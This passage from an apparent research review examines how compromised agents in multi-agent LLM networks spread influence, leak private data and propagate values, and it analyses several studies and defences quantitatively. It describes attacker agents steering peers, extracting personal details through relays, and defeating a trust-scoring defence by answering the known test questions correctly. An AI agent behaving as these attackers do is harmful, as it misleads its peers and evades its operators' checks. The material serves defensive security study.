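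In the model, the group's final average belief is a weighted average of all the starting beliefs, and an agent's influence is the weight on its own starting belief. If all six agents had equal influence, each would have 0.167. In the example, the attacker has (1 + 5 · 0.50)/6 = 0.58 at the hub, 0.31 in the complete graph and 0.23 on a leaf. The close resemblance to the measured success rates is a coincidence, because the weight of one half was an arbitrary choice and the success rate counts answers that flip, not average beliefs.

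Adding agents helps unless the attacker is at the hub. With 100 agents instead of six, and the same weights, the normal agents settle at 0.01 in the complete graph and 0.003 with the attacker on a leaf. With the attacker at the hub, they stay at 0.50 because each leaf still hears only the attacker. When the researchers increased the number of agents from four to eight, attack success generally fell, but it fell least when the attacker was at the hub.

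The attacker's position doesn't affect the final outcome if the normal agents have no attachment to their starting beliefs (γ = 0). A single attacker that never changes its answer then eventually brings every agent connected to it, directly or through other agents, to that answer, though this takes longer from a leaf.

### How good the fit is

Abedini and colleagues chose the parameters that minimised the squared difference between the model's beliefs and the beliefs the agents reported. Over all rounds, the average R², the share of the variation that the model reproduces, ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 depending on the language model and the dataset. When they fitted the parameters to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest of the six language models, had the worst fit in both tests.

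Two things limit what these figures show. The discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing changes after round 7 might do nearly as well. The prompts also tell the agents how far to shift their beliefs, so an agent that follows them is already doing something close to weighted averaging. A "highly agreeable" agent is told to shift its belief by 70–80% whenever another agent gives any reasoning, and a "moderately agreeable" one by 30–40% if the other agent exposes a flaw in its argument.

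The attention weights also appear to be among the fitted parameters here. According to *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), such a fit does not separate the agents' own traits from the effects of the particular graph. Parameters fitted on a star may therefore not carry over to a complete graph.

Other tests of the Friedkin-Johnsen model have had mixed results. Yulong He and colleagues report in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) that opinions in LLM dialogues were largely consistent with the model, except those of Mistral Large. The model also implies that beliefs can't leave the range of the starting beliefs. If all agents start by giving an answer a probability between 20% and 60%, none can end at 80%. But *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that the beliefs of some LLM families do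 leave this range. The model seems good enough to explain why an attacker at the hub does better, but not to predict how often an attack on a new system will succeed.

### Models and personalities

The following averages, over both datasets and all four trait combinations, come from Abedini and colleagues' detailed results.

| | Hub | Complete graph | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
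| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

For all six models, the attacker does best at the hub, second best at a leaf and worst in the complete graph. In the 48 individual combinations of model, dataset and traits, the hub attacker did better than the leaf attacker in all 48 and better than the attacker in the complete graph in 47. The leaf attacker did better than the attacker in the complete graph in only 37, so that part of the ranking is less certain. The choice of model matters about as much as position. An attacker at a leaf among Ministral agents succeeds more often than one at the hub among MiniMax agents.

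The effect of prompted traits also depends on the graph. With the attacker at the hub, raising the normal agents' agreeableness from medium to high increased the average success rate from 0.51 to 0.80. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate rose from 0.21 to 0.95. In the complete graph, though, the same change lowered the success rate for two models, from 0.138 to 0.045 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.155 to 0.025 for GPT-5 mini. (The caption of the results table calls this trait stubbornness, but the attacker, which is supposed to be very stubborn, has the low setting, so the trait appears to be agreeableness.)

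This contradicts the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which agents that are more open to others always give the attacker more influence. A likely reason is that agreeable agents follow majorities. They are prompted to shift by 85–95% if several agents agree, and in the complete graph the agents that agree with each other are mostly honest. In a star, each leaf is connected only to the hub, so it has no majority to follow.

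### What a hub has besides its degree

The attacker at the hub of the star and the attacker in the complete graph both have five links, but one succeeds twice as often as the other, so degree can't explain the difference. The table compares three measures of the attacker's position, with the eigenvector scores scaled as in NetSafe.

| Attacker's position | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality | Attack success rate |
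|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of the star | 5 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.65 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of the star | 1 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.24 |

Betweenness separates the hub from the other two positions but gives those two the same score. Eigenvector centrality, which also came closest in NetSafe, puts all three in the right order. So does PageRank, with 0.47, 0.17 and 0.11. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a measure that gives three different values has a one in six chance of ordering them correctly by luck. Within the star, where only the attacker's position changes, all the measures agree, so that comparison can't show which is better.

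Degree doesn't measure how many other sources the receivers have. A leaf gets everything it reads from the hub, while an agent in the complete graph gets only a fifth of what it reads from the attacker. An attacker at the hub also keeps the honest agents from hearing each other. To estimate how much harm an agent could do, an operator should therefore count its neighbours' links as well as its own.

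Agents in identical positions can still differ in influence. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied five agents in a complete graph with no attacker, where every agent has the same score on every centrality measure. They fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model and found that a few agents dominated the outcome, though not the same ones for every question. Agents that were stubborn, or more confident than the others at the start, tended to win. A classifier using such traits, which the message graph doesn't record, could tell whether an agent would be the most influential with an accuracy of 0.9.

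Abedini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the system's owner first gives each agent ten questions with known answers, then labels its messages with a trust score based on its accuracy. With Qwen3-235B, this lowered the attack success rate, averaged over the three positions, from 0.22 to 0.03. That average implies that the hub attacker's rate fell to about 0.1 or less, from about 0.5 in the corresponding runs without the defence.

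In the model, trust scores shouldn't help against a hub attacker, since a leaf with one neighbour gives that neighbour all of its attention. They may help in practice because the prompt tells each agent to include itself in the trust ranking, so a leaf can rank itself above the hub. The defence backfires if the attacker knows which questions are the test and answers them correctly. The attacker's success rate for Qwen3-235B then rose to 0.61, almost three times the rate with no defence. That rate dropped to 0.08 when the owner kept checking answers on a random 20% of later questions.

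### Ten thousand agents and two words

Passaro and colleagues studied a different kind of harm, in which a minority overturns a convention the population has already settled on. Their agents play the naming game. Two agents meet, and each says one of two words, such as "he" or "she". Both gain points if they say the same word and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and uses them to choose its next word. Nobody tells the agents to agree as a population, but they usually end up using the same word.

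The researchers reused behaviour that Flint and colleagues had earlier extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, rather than running 10,000 live language models. For each model, a table gives the probability of saying each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories. In tests, the tables closely reproduced the behaviour of live models. The eleven word pairs come from a benchmark of social stereotypes, so the models often prefer one word to the other.

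The researchers attacked a convention by replacing some agents with committed agents, which always say the other word. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of 200 runs. They measured it on two networks, one with links spread more unequally than the other. In the more unequal network, agents have between 4 and 100 links, with a mean of 8.64. About half have four or five, while 2.5% have 36 or more. In the more equal one, the mean is 4.76 and large hubs are rare. The committed agents were either those with the most links, those with the fewest, or a random selection.

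The table gives the median critical fraction over all four models, eleven word pairs and both directions of change, with the mean in brackets.

| | Hubs | Random agents | Low-degree agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More unequal network | 2.6% (9.0%) | 16.0% (21.1%) | 34.9% (36.6%) |
| More equal network | 6.4% (14.5%) | 12.8% (19.0%) | 15.4% (21.3%) |

In a population of 10,000 on the more unequal network, overturning a convention typically takes 260 hubs, 1,600 random agents or 3,490 low-degree agents. Apart from ties, this order holds in every condition the researchers tested. This is the best evidence so far that an agent's degree predicts the damage it can do.

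The choice of words can matter far more than the agents' position in the network. With QwQ-32B and the pair "young" and "old", one convention survives until 97.7% of the agents are committed, even if they are the best-connected ones. Fewer than 0.1% can overturn the opposite convention. Such extreme cases also make the means much higher than the medians. In another 15 conditions, all with Llama, the established convention collapsed without any committed agents.

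The shape of the network had a less consistent effect. When committed agents were placed at random, they had to make up 28.8% of a Phi-4 population to overturn its preferred word once it had settled on it in a complete graph, but only 12.8% in a network where every agent had four links. The required share also fell for GPT-4o, from 16.6% to 12.2%, but rose for Llama, from 23.7% to 30.7%. Sparser networks were easier to overturn in five of the eight combinations of model and direction, which is another reason to doubt NetSafe's advice to prefer fewer links.

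### Do hubs just talk more?

Each meeting in these simulations is between two agents joined by a randomly chosen link, and both speak. An agent with 50 links therefore speaks ten times as often as one with five. The hubs might overturn conventions so easily because of their position in the network, or just because the other agents hear from them so often.

The degree statistics allow a comparison. A group's share of all speaking turns is its share of the agents multiplied by its mean degree and divided by the mean degree of the whole network. In the more unequal network, the 2.5% of agents with the most links have a mean degree of 54.81, so their share is

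2.5% · 54.81 / 8.64 = 15.9%

For random agents, the share of turns equals the share of agents, 16.0%. The 34.9% of agents with the fewest links have a mean degree between 4 and 4.36, which gives them between 16.2% and 17.6% of the turns. The three critical fractions differ by a factor of 13, but the corresponding shares of speaking turns are almost the same.

The more equal network gives the same result. The critical share of turns is 12.8% for random agents and 15.4% · 4 / 4.76 = 12.9% for low-degree agents. For hubs it is about 12.5%, if the degrees follow the distribution the researchers specified. These are medians over many conditions, and a proper test would compare the shares condition by condition. But they suggest that a committed minority needs a certain share of the conversation, and that its position matters mainly because it determines how large a share the minority gets.

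Passaro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how conventions form. Hubs tend to reach a given level of agreement slightly earlier than other agents. To test why, the researchers reshuffled all links before every meeting, so that each agent kept its degree but had no lasting neighbours. At the 80% level of agreement, the hubs' lead barely changed, so the researchers attribute that lead to how often hubs interact. They did not repeat this test for committed minorities.

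They also tried picking a random agent first and then one of its neighbours, but only to study how conventions form. Under this rule, an agent with 54.81 links takes about 7.3 turns per round instead of 12.7. If only speaking turns matter, the median critical fraction for hubs in the more unequal network should rise from 2.6% to about 6%, which an experiment could easily check.

The star experiment has the same problem. Each agent sends one message per round along each of its links, so an attacker at the hub sends 5 of the 10 messages in a round (0.50), compared with 5 of 30 in the complete graph (0.17) and 1 of 10 on a leaf (0.10). The success rates follow the same order. For a real system with a message log, an agent's share of the messages that others receive may therefore be a better warning sign than its number of links, which does not measure how much the agent uses them.

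### Where degree and betweenness disagree

Passaro and colleagues ranked agents only by degree, and their networks would make it hard to test any other measure. The links are random apart from the degrees, with the chance of a link between two agents proportional to the product of their degrees. A matrix of such chances has an eigenvector exactly proportional to degree, so choosing the committed agents by eigenvector centrality would give nearly the same list. Betweenness probably would too, since these networks have no separate teams joined by an agent with few links.

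The seven-agent graph with two teams and the courier D does have this structure. We can also use it to work out what the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts when the measures rank agents differently. As before, the attacker stays at 1 and everyone else puts half their weight on a starting value of 0. The other six agents then settle at a mean of 0.168 if the attacker is C, 0.104 if it is D and 0.102 if it is A. C has the most links of the three. D and A do almost the same damage and have two links each, although D has the highest betweenness in the graph and A has a betweenness of zero.

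This makes sense for an attacker that only argues for its own opinion, as in both studies. High betweenness gives it no extra power, because the agents in these experiments don't forward messages. If D had to pass one team's findings to the other, it could alter the findings without persuading anyone.

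## Path length and the leakage of private information

An agent trying to learn a secret depends on every agent between itself and the one that holds the secret. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent personal data, had another try to obtain it, and varied the positions of both within six small networks. They concluded that leakage falls as the distance between the two agents grows, and that complete graphs leak most and chains least. Their detailed tables support the claim about distance better than the ranking of topologies. The figures below come from the preprint, posted in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. The study later appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026.

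### The MAMA experiment

The framework is called MAMA, short for Multi-Agent Memory Attack. Each network has four to six agents: a target, an attacker and two to four ordinary agents. The topologies are a chain, a ring, a binary tree, a star, a wheel (which the paper calls "star-ring") and a complete graph, all with two-way links. The main runs use two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. An appendix adds GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

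All agents work on the same general question, such as what a unique identifier on an adoption certificate is for. Only the target sees an invented certificate with a child's name, date of birth, country and identifier, none of which it needs to answer the question. The target is told to use its private knowledge when relevant but to be cautious about sharing sensitive information. The attacker is told to ask questions and collect every type of information mentioned in the task. The ordinary agents are told only to cooperate, and their instructions don't mention privacy.

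As in NetSafe, the agents first answer alone and then revise their responses after reading their neighbours', here for up to ten rounds. Neighbours don't see each other's memories, so a detail travels only if someone writes it into a response. The measure of leakage is

leak rate = (personal details in the attacker's final messages) / (all personal details)

A detail counts as leaked only if its exact text appears in the attacker's own message. A run ends early if one message contains all the details for that task. With 104 details and three runs, there are 312 possible leaks for each placement of attacker and target, so one leaked detail adds 0.32 percentage points to the leak rate.

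### Which topologies leak most

The table gives the mean leak rate in percent over the placements tested, with the mean path length of each six-agent graph. (For the tree, this assumes that the agents fill it from the top, left to right.)

| | Mean path length (6 agents) | Llama, 4 / 5 / 6 agents | DeepSeek, 4 / 5 / 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 29.3 / 29.0 / 25.3 | 16.4 / 17.0 / 18.4 |
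| Wheel | 1.33 | 25.5 / 20.7 / 23.2 | 14.6 / 16.7 / 14.9 |
| Star | 1.67 | 23.9 / 22.4 / 23.1 | 14.3 / 15.7 / 16.1 |
| Ring | 1.80 | 24.2 / 18.0 / 17.0 | 15.4 / 11.9 / 12.5 |
| Tree | 2.13 | 17.7 / 7.2 / 15.4 | 15.0 / 11.5 / 12.1 |
| Chain | 2.33 | 19.0 / 15.9 / 12.8 | 11.7 / 13.1 / 11.3 |

With six agents, ranking the graphs by mean path length gives exactly the same order as ranking them by Llama's leak rates. DeepSeek's order is the same except that the star and the wheel are swapped. The number of links is a worse predictor, because the star has five links, the same as the chain, but leaks about as much as the wheel, which has ten.

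The complete graph leaks most in all six combinations of model and size. The chain leaks least in three and the tree in the other three, although Liu and colleagues describe the chain as lowest for both models. The tree's 7.2% is probably an artefact, because the researchers tested a random third of the tree placements and the five-agent sample appears to contain no pair of neighbours.

Small differences in this table mean little. With four agents, a wheel is the same network as a complete graph, because a hub and a ring of three link every pair. Yet the rates for the two still differ by 3.8 points with Llama and 1.7 with DeepSeek.

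The averages also depend on which placements the researchers counted. Two of the three star placements involve the hub, but random placement would involve it only a third of the time. If every placement were equally likely, Llama's six-agent rate would fall from 23.1% to about 18% for the star and rise from 17.0% to about 19% for the ring, making the ring's rate the higher of the two.

Liu and colleagues say that topologies rank the same regardless of the model, but the results in their appendix contradict this. With GPT-4o-mini, the complete graph never has the highest average leakage, and the tree has the highest when there are six agents. The GPT averages are all below 8%, so a handful of leaked details can change the order.

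*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026), which involved no attacker, also found no fixed ranking of topologies. Across 485 ordinary workplace scenarios, it measured how often protected data reached agents that were not authorised to receive it and were present only because the network had grown. With Qwen3-32B, a hierarchy of seven agents had the highest rate, 49.9%. With the other three models, rates differed little between the larger topologies. The choice of model mattered more, with rates of 9.3–11.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 57.1–65.8% for GPT-5 mini.

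### Distance, centrality and rounds

The six-agent chain is the cleanest test of distance because it always has the same five links and exactly one route between any two agents. The percentages below are the published rates averaged over all placements at each distance.

| Distance | Relays between | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25.0 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
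| 2 | 1 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Leakage falls with distance for all four models, but at different speeds. Llama's leakage rate roughly halves with each relay. DeepSeek's hardly changes with the first relay and is still almost half its starting value after four. In Llama's six-agent ring, the rate falls from 29.5% for neighbours to 15.4% at distance two and 6.1% for agents on opposite sides. Reachability couldn't predict these differences, because every agent in these networks can reach every other.

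A central target leaks more on average. In the chain of Llama agents, the leakage rate across all attacker positions is 9.3% for a target at the end, 14.5% for one in the second position and 15.1% for one in the third. For DeepSeek, the rates are 8.3%, 12.5% and 13.5%. But a central target is also closer to most attackers. The mean distance is 1.8 for a target in the third position and 3.0 for one at the end.

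In a star, the hub is one edge from every leaf, so swapping a hub target and a leaf attacker changes the target's centrality but not the distance between them. Averaged over the three network sizes, Llama leaks 28.5% when the target is the hub and 25.9% when it is the leaf. DeepSeek leaks less when the target is the hub, at 14.7% compared with 17.6%. These results give little sign that the target's centrality matters beyond the shorter distances it brings.

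In all six topologies, leakage rises steeply in the first two or three rounds and levels off by the third or fourth. A private detail takes at least one round to cross each link, so more distant attackers also have to wait longer for it.

### What a relay does to a secret

For a detail to reach a distant attacker, the target must write it into a response, each relay must repeat it, and the attacker must write it out. A relay may omit the detail because the question doesn't call for it, summarise it ("the certificate lists a date of birth"), or refuse to repeat it because it looks private.

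Liu and colleagues don't measure how often each of these happens. Omission is probably common, since the tasks can be solved without the private details. Refusal probably happens mostly at the target, since social security numbers, credit card numbers and similar identifiers leaked at rates near zero in every topology, while dates, times and places leaked most.

Suppose that each relay passes a detail on with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of getting past m relays is then

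P = r^m

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that the strength of a signal declines geometrically in the same way along a chain whose relays add no new evidence. If r is 0.5, half of the details get past one relay, a quarter past two and an eighth past three. Llama leaks 25.0% between neighbours, so the predicted rates are 12.5%, 6.3% and 3.1%, close to the measured 11.9%, 4.9% and 2.9%. To fit DeepSeek's results, r would have to be about 0.8.

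Extra routes weaken the protection, because the detail needs to get through on only one of them. With k separate routes of m relays each,

P = 1 − (1 − r^m)^k

Repeated rounds follow the same formula if every round is a fresh attempt. For r = 0.5, the chances are as follows.

| | One route | Two routes | Three routes | One route, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
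| Two relays | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Three relays | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Two routes with two relays each therefore leak almost as much as one route with a single relay, and with five attempts even three relays leak about as much as one relay with one attempt. These estimates are upper limits. A relay that withholds a phone number in round two because it looks private will probably withhold it in round three too, so later attempts add less than the formula assumes.

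The leak rate levels off after round four, but this doesn't show that further rounds are harmless, because the rate counts only what appears in the attacker's final message. If an attacker mentions a birth date in round three but only something else in round ten, the leak rate doesn't count the birth date, even though a real attacker could have kept a note of it.

### Is it really distance?

The topology averages mix the effects of distance and density, since a complete graph has both the most links and the shortest paths. Comparing individual placements at the same distance separates the two. Between neighbours, Llama leaks 25.0% in a six-agent chain with five links and 25.3% in a complete graph with fifteen. DeepSeek leaks more in the complete graph (18.7% against 13.7%), while both GPT models leak more in the chain. Density therefore has no consistent effect at a fixed distance, and adding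 a link matters mainly when it brings the attacker closer. For example, leakage between two outer agents in Llama's six-agent star is 12.8%, but it rises to 25.3% when a ring is added to form a wheel and links the two directly.

The evidence on the number of routes is weaker. Opposite agents in a four-agent ring have two routes with one relay each, while agents at distance two in a four-agent chain have one. Llama leaks 18.6% in the ring and 12.3% in the chain, a ratio of 1.5, as the formula predicts for r = 0.5. The other three models also leak more in the ring. But in the five-agent wheel and star, Llama and DeepSeek leak less where there are more routes. Two unlinked outer agents have three one-relay routes in the wheel and only one in the star, yet Llama leaks 13.8% in the wheel and 19.9% in the star, and DeepSeek 10.9% and 13.1%. Perhaps the attacker attends less to each source when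 it reads three neighbours instead of one. The design can't settle this, because adding a route also changes how many messages the agents read.

The experiment also doesn't separate two effects of distance. Relays may drop the attacker's questions before they reach a distant target, so that it never sees a request for the data, or they may drop the answers on the way back. And because only exact text counts as a leak, no leak is recorded when a relay changes "2015-07-26" to "July 2015", even though most of the information gets through. Each relay is another opportunity for such rewording, so the table may overstate how much protection distance gives.

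The leak rate also doesn't count what the relaying agents learn. If the attacker and the target are at opposite ends of a six-agent chain, four other agents may see the data before the attacker does. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a privacy benchmark, multi-agent systems leaked private data in their final output less often than single agents did (27.2% against 43.2%), but counting internal messages and shared memory raised total exposure to 68.9%.

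### Shared memory removes the distance

Intermediate agents protect private information only if it has to pass through them. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared two software frameworks on the same seven-agent hierarchy. In AutoGen, where agents pass messages, protected data reached the added agents in 34.0% of runs when at least one was a direct neighbour of the first agent to access the data, but in only 2.8% when all were further away. In LangGraph, the corresponding rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. They attribute the difference to LangGraph's shared state, which later agents can read, though they note that scheduling and other differences may contribute.

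A longer pipeline can also increase the risk of a leak. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (*PRISM*, 2026) studied pipelines in which every output goes into a shared context that all later agents read. If each of m later agents independently repeats a secret with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.5, this chance is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88 for one, two and three agents. In a chain where each agent must relay the secret to the next, the chance that it gets through is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.13. In the *PRISM* experiments, leakage increased steadily as the pipeline grew from one agent to four. A message graph that omits the shared context would show these agents as far apart, even though they all read the same text.

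### Errors, opinions and instructions

MAMA tests only personal data, which a relay has reasons to leave out. Relays may treat a false statement differently, since it can look like an ordinary part of the task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), agents passed a twelve-fact work briefing through six relays, with instructions to repeat all of it. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, or r of about 0.995. A much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61–82%. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chain, the wrong name survived three more relays in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format. At such rates, a few extra relays give almost no protection against false statements.

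These high rates depend on the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of simulations with groups of LLMs, attributes the accuracy of earlier "rumour chains" to instructions to pass the message on as accurately as possible. The pass-on probability depends on the task and its instructions as well as the model, so MAMA's values may not hold in another system.

For opinions, the result lies in between. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, had three agents judge in turn whether a Taiwanese politician should be recalled, and gave the first agent ten one-sided social media comments. On a scale from −1 to 1, the comments shifted the first agent's view by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078. Each agent also had its own evidence and moved partly back towards what that evidence implied. An agent that passed on messages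 without evidence of its own could not move back in this way, which may partly explain why distance from the attacker predicted accuracy so unevenly in NetSafe.

MAMA doesn't test harmful instructions either, and the relay calculation may not apply to them. A relay can obey an instruction as well as forward it, so the first relay may do the damage before the message goes further. An instruction can also include a request to pass it on, which could make r much higher than it is for a birth date that nobody asked the relay to repeat.

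## ValueFlow: how much of an agent's influence the graph explains

The experiments so far placed an attacker in a network and then looked for a measure that matched the damage. In *VALUEFLOW*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) started with a formula that predicts an agent's influence from its position in the graph and one number for how easily the agents are swayed. To test it, they shifted one agent's expressed values and measured how far the system's final answers moved. The formula explained about 12% of the variation in that movement.

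### Measuring a shift in values

The values come from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire with 56 items such as equality, wealth and national security. For each value, the agents answer ten yes-or-no questions in a sentence or two. Another LLM rates each answer from 0 for a firm no to 10 for a firm yes, with the scale reversed for questions where "yes" means rejecting the value. An agent's score for a value is the mean of its ten ratings.

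The researchers perturb an agent by adding to its input answers written by agents prompted to take an extreme position on the value. These answers push the agent's score towards 10 if it is normally below 6, and towards 0 otherwise.

An agent's own responsiveness is its β-susceptibility. To estimate it, the researchers let one agent read five answers, vary how extreme these are, and fit a straight line:

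y = β · x̄ + c

Here x̄ is the mean score of the answers the agent reads, and y is the score of its own answer. If β is 0.5, the agent's score changes by one point when x̄ changes by two.

Averaged over the 56 values, β is 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. β also differs between values. For Qwen3-8B, it is 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns but averages 0.45 for values such as equality, honesty and forgiveness. The agent responds partly to its peers' confident tone. When the peers wrote assertively but said nothing about the value, the agent's score moved by 1.94 points, compared with 6.12 when they argued for or against it.

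The second measure, system susceptibility (SS), describes the whole network:

SS = mean over the output agents of |score with perturbation − score without| / size of the perturbation

The output agents are the ones whose answers count as the system's result. An SS of 0.2 means that their scores move, on average, by a fifth of the shift the researchers tried to cause in the perturbed agent. An individual output agent can be affected much more than this average. In 60 tests, the most affected output agent's score moved about 2.4 times as far as the average.

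### A prediction from structure

The formula for an agent v is

predicted SS(v) = β · R(v) / (1 + in-degree(v))

The predicted effect grows with R(v), the share of output agents that v's messages can reach. The denominator represents dilution, because an injected answer should affect an agent less when the agent also reads many unperturbed answers.

Suppose that A, B and C write to a hub, H, which writes to the two output agents, X and Y.

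```
A ─┐     ┌─> X
B ─┼─> H ┤
C ─┘     └─> Y
```

Both A and H can reach both outputs, so R is 1 for each. With Qwen3-8B's average β of 0.56, the predictions are

A: 0.56 · 1 / (1 + 0) = 0.56

H: 0.56 · 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.14

According to the formula, one of three contributors has four times the influence of the hub that every message passes through. This odd result arises because the formula counts dilution only at the perturbed agent. When A is perturbed, the formula leaves out the dilution at H, which also reads B and C and so gets only a third of its input from A. The formula also applies β only once, although every agent along the way responds only partially to its input.

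We can redo the calculation step by step, assuming that all agents follow the fitted line and that the injected answer counts as one message. A push of 1 at A moves A by β, H by β²/3 and the outputs by β³/3. A push of 1 at H moves H by β/4 and the outputs by β²/4:

from A: 0.56³ / 3 = 0.059

from H: 0.56² / 4 = 0.078

Now the hub has more influence than A. But if β is above 0.75, A again has more, so in this graph even the ranking of the two positions depends on which value the researchers perturb.

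### How well it fits

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 combinations of value, topology and perturbed position, all with Qwen3-8B agents. The topologies were a chain, a tree, a star, a mesh and two layered networks. The correlation between predicted and measured SS was 0.67 in the mesh, 0.52 in the chain and −0.23 in the star. Across all combinations it was 0.34, which leaves about 88% of the variance unexplained.

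ValueFlow attributes the failure in the star to centralised aggregation, without going into detail. The example above shows one way this could happen, since a hub dilutes whatever its contributors send and the formula doesn't account for that dilution. The negative sign may be due to chance. If the 144 combinations are spread evenly over the six topologies, each correlation uses 24, too few to distinguish −0.23 from zero.

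The better results in the mesh and the chain may be due more to β than to the graph. The formula includes β, which differs between values, so its predictions could correlate with the outcomes even if position didn't matter. Across six values, β alone had a correlation of 0.76 with a value's mean SS, though six values are too few for a firm conclusion. Liu and colleagues don't report how well β alone predicts the 144 individual combinations, so we can't tell how much the graph terms add. In a chain, the formula gives the first agent twice the score of any other because that agent reads nobody, yet they warn that in sequential pipelines the agents next to the output pose the greatest risk.

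Some of the unexplained 88% is measurement noise, and some probably comes from what the formula omits, so it is not all due to how language models behave, contrary to what Liu and colleagues suggest. A formula that included dilution at every step would use the same graph and might explain more.

The overall figure also combines networks that are hard to compare. SS is an average over output agents, and the networks have between four and eleven nodes, so pushing one node is a larger intervention in some networks than in others. Liu and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on comparisons between positions within the same topology. They report average SS for each topology, from 0.21 in the mesh to 0.11 in the tree, only as a description.

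A second experiment shows how much the task matters. Three Qwen3-8B agents wrote an opinion piece in sequence, as planner, drafter and reviser, and only the planner had instructions to hold a certain value. When that value was detachment, another model rated the three texts 7.00, 7.00 and 6.89 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.00 at every stage without the instruction. The value survived two agents that knew nothing about it, probably because their job was to turn an outline into prose rather than to give their own view. (Ratings at the top of the scale could hide some weakening.)

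### When a message changes what the receiver does

We can tell whether a message changed what the receiver did only if we know what the receiver would have done without it. Zhu (2026) measured this directly in *SwarmSafe-Delta* by running the upstream agents once, saving their message, and then giving the same receiver either the real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format.

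In a simulated workplace task, such as approving a payment, the receiver (called the executor) chooses whether to check the prerequisites and then proceed, proceed directly, or do nothing. The software carries out the chosen action in two versions of the task that differ in one fact, such as whether the approval exists. Proceeding directly is harmless in one version and breaks the rules in the other. Code, rather than an LLM judge, determines whether a violation occurred.

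Zhu ran the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next 80B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B. In the main setting, two specialists and a coordinator worked upstream of the executor. In 48 "optional" tasks, the executor could find the safe action without help. In 12 "required-route" tasks, it needed the upstream message to know where to look up a prerequisite. Each model did each task five times. The figures are percentages.

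| | Real message | Placebo | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional: rule violations | 21.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Optional: success in the harmless version | 96.5 | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| Required-route: safe completion in the risky version | 88.7 | 22.1 | 14.6 |

In the optional tasks, the real message raised violations by 16.4 points over the placebo (95% confidence interval 13.1 to 19.5). In the required-route tasks, it raised safe completion by 74.2 points over no message (66.7 to 81.2) and reduced violations from 10.0% to zero. The second result follows partly from the design, because Zhu set up those tasks so that the executor would lack the information. Even so, the same kind of link was harmful in the optional tasks and protective in the required-route tasks.

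The information the receiver needs is only part of the explanation. In a follow-up on the optional tasks, Zhu sorted the coordinators' messages by the action they recommended. When the coordinator recommended proceeding directly, the executor broke the rules in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 of 219 when a neutral text replaced the message. When the coordinator recommended checking first, the executor broke the rules in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 with the neutral text. All 932 messages travelled along the same link, from coordinator to executor, so any measure computed from the graph alone gives them the same score regardless of what they recommended.

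The models differed mainly in the advice they gave. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended proceeding directly, and its messages had no effect on violations. Llama 4 Maverick recommended it in 60 of 240 messages, and its real messages raised violations by 14.2 points over the neutral text. Qwen3 Next recommended it in 78 of 240, and its real messages raised violations by 31.7 points. Because the coordinator and the executor always ran on the same model, the experiment can't separate a tendency to give bad advice from a tendency to follow it.

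These are average effects, and we still can't tell from a single log whether a particular message caused a particular action. When Zhu reran 192 cases with identical prompts, the executor's choice changed in 14 of them. The tasks are also synthetic, with one decision each, so we can't infer much from the violation rates about how often deployed agents break rules.

### Roles, topology and memory

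Zhu changed the message and kept the team the same, whereas *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 ways of organising the agents. It studies misuse, in which a malicious user asks the system to do something harmful and no agent is compromised. The tests use three sets of harmful tasks: 100 in a web browser (BrowserART), 160 in programming (RedCode-Gen) and 44 on a desktop computer (OS-Harm).

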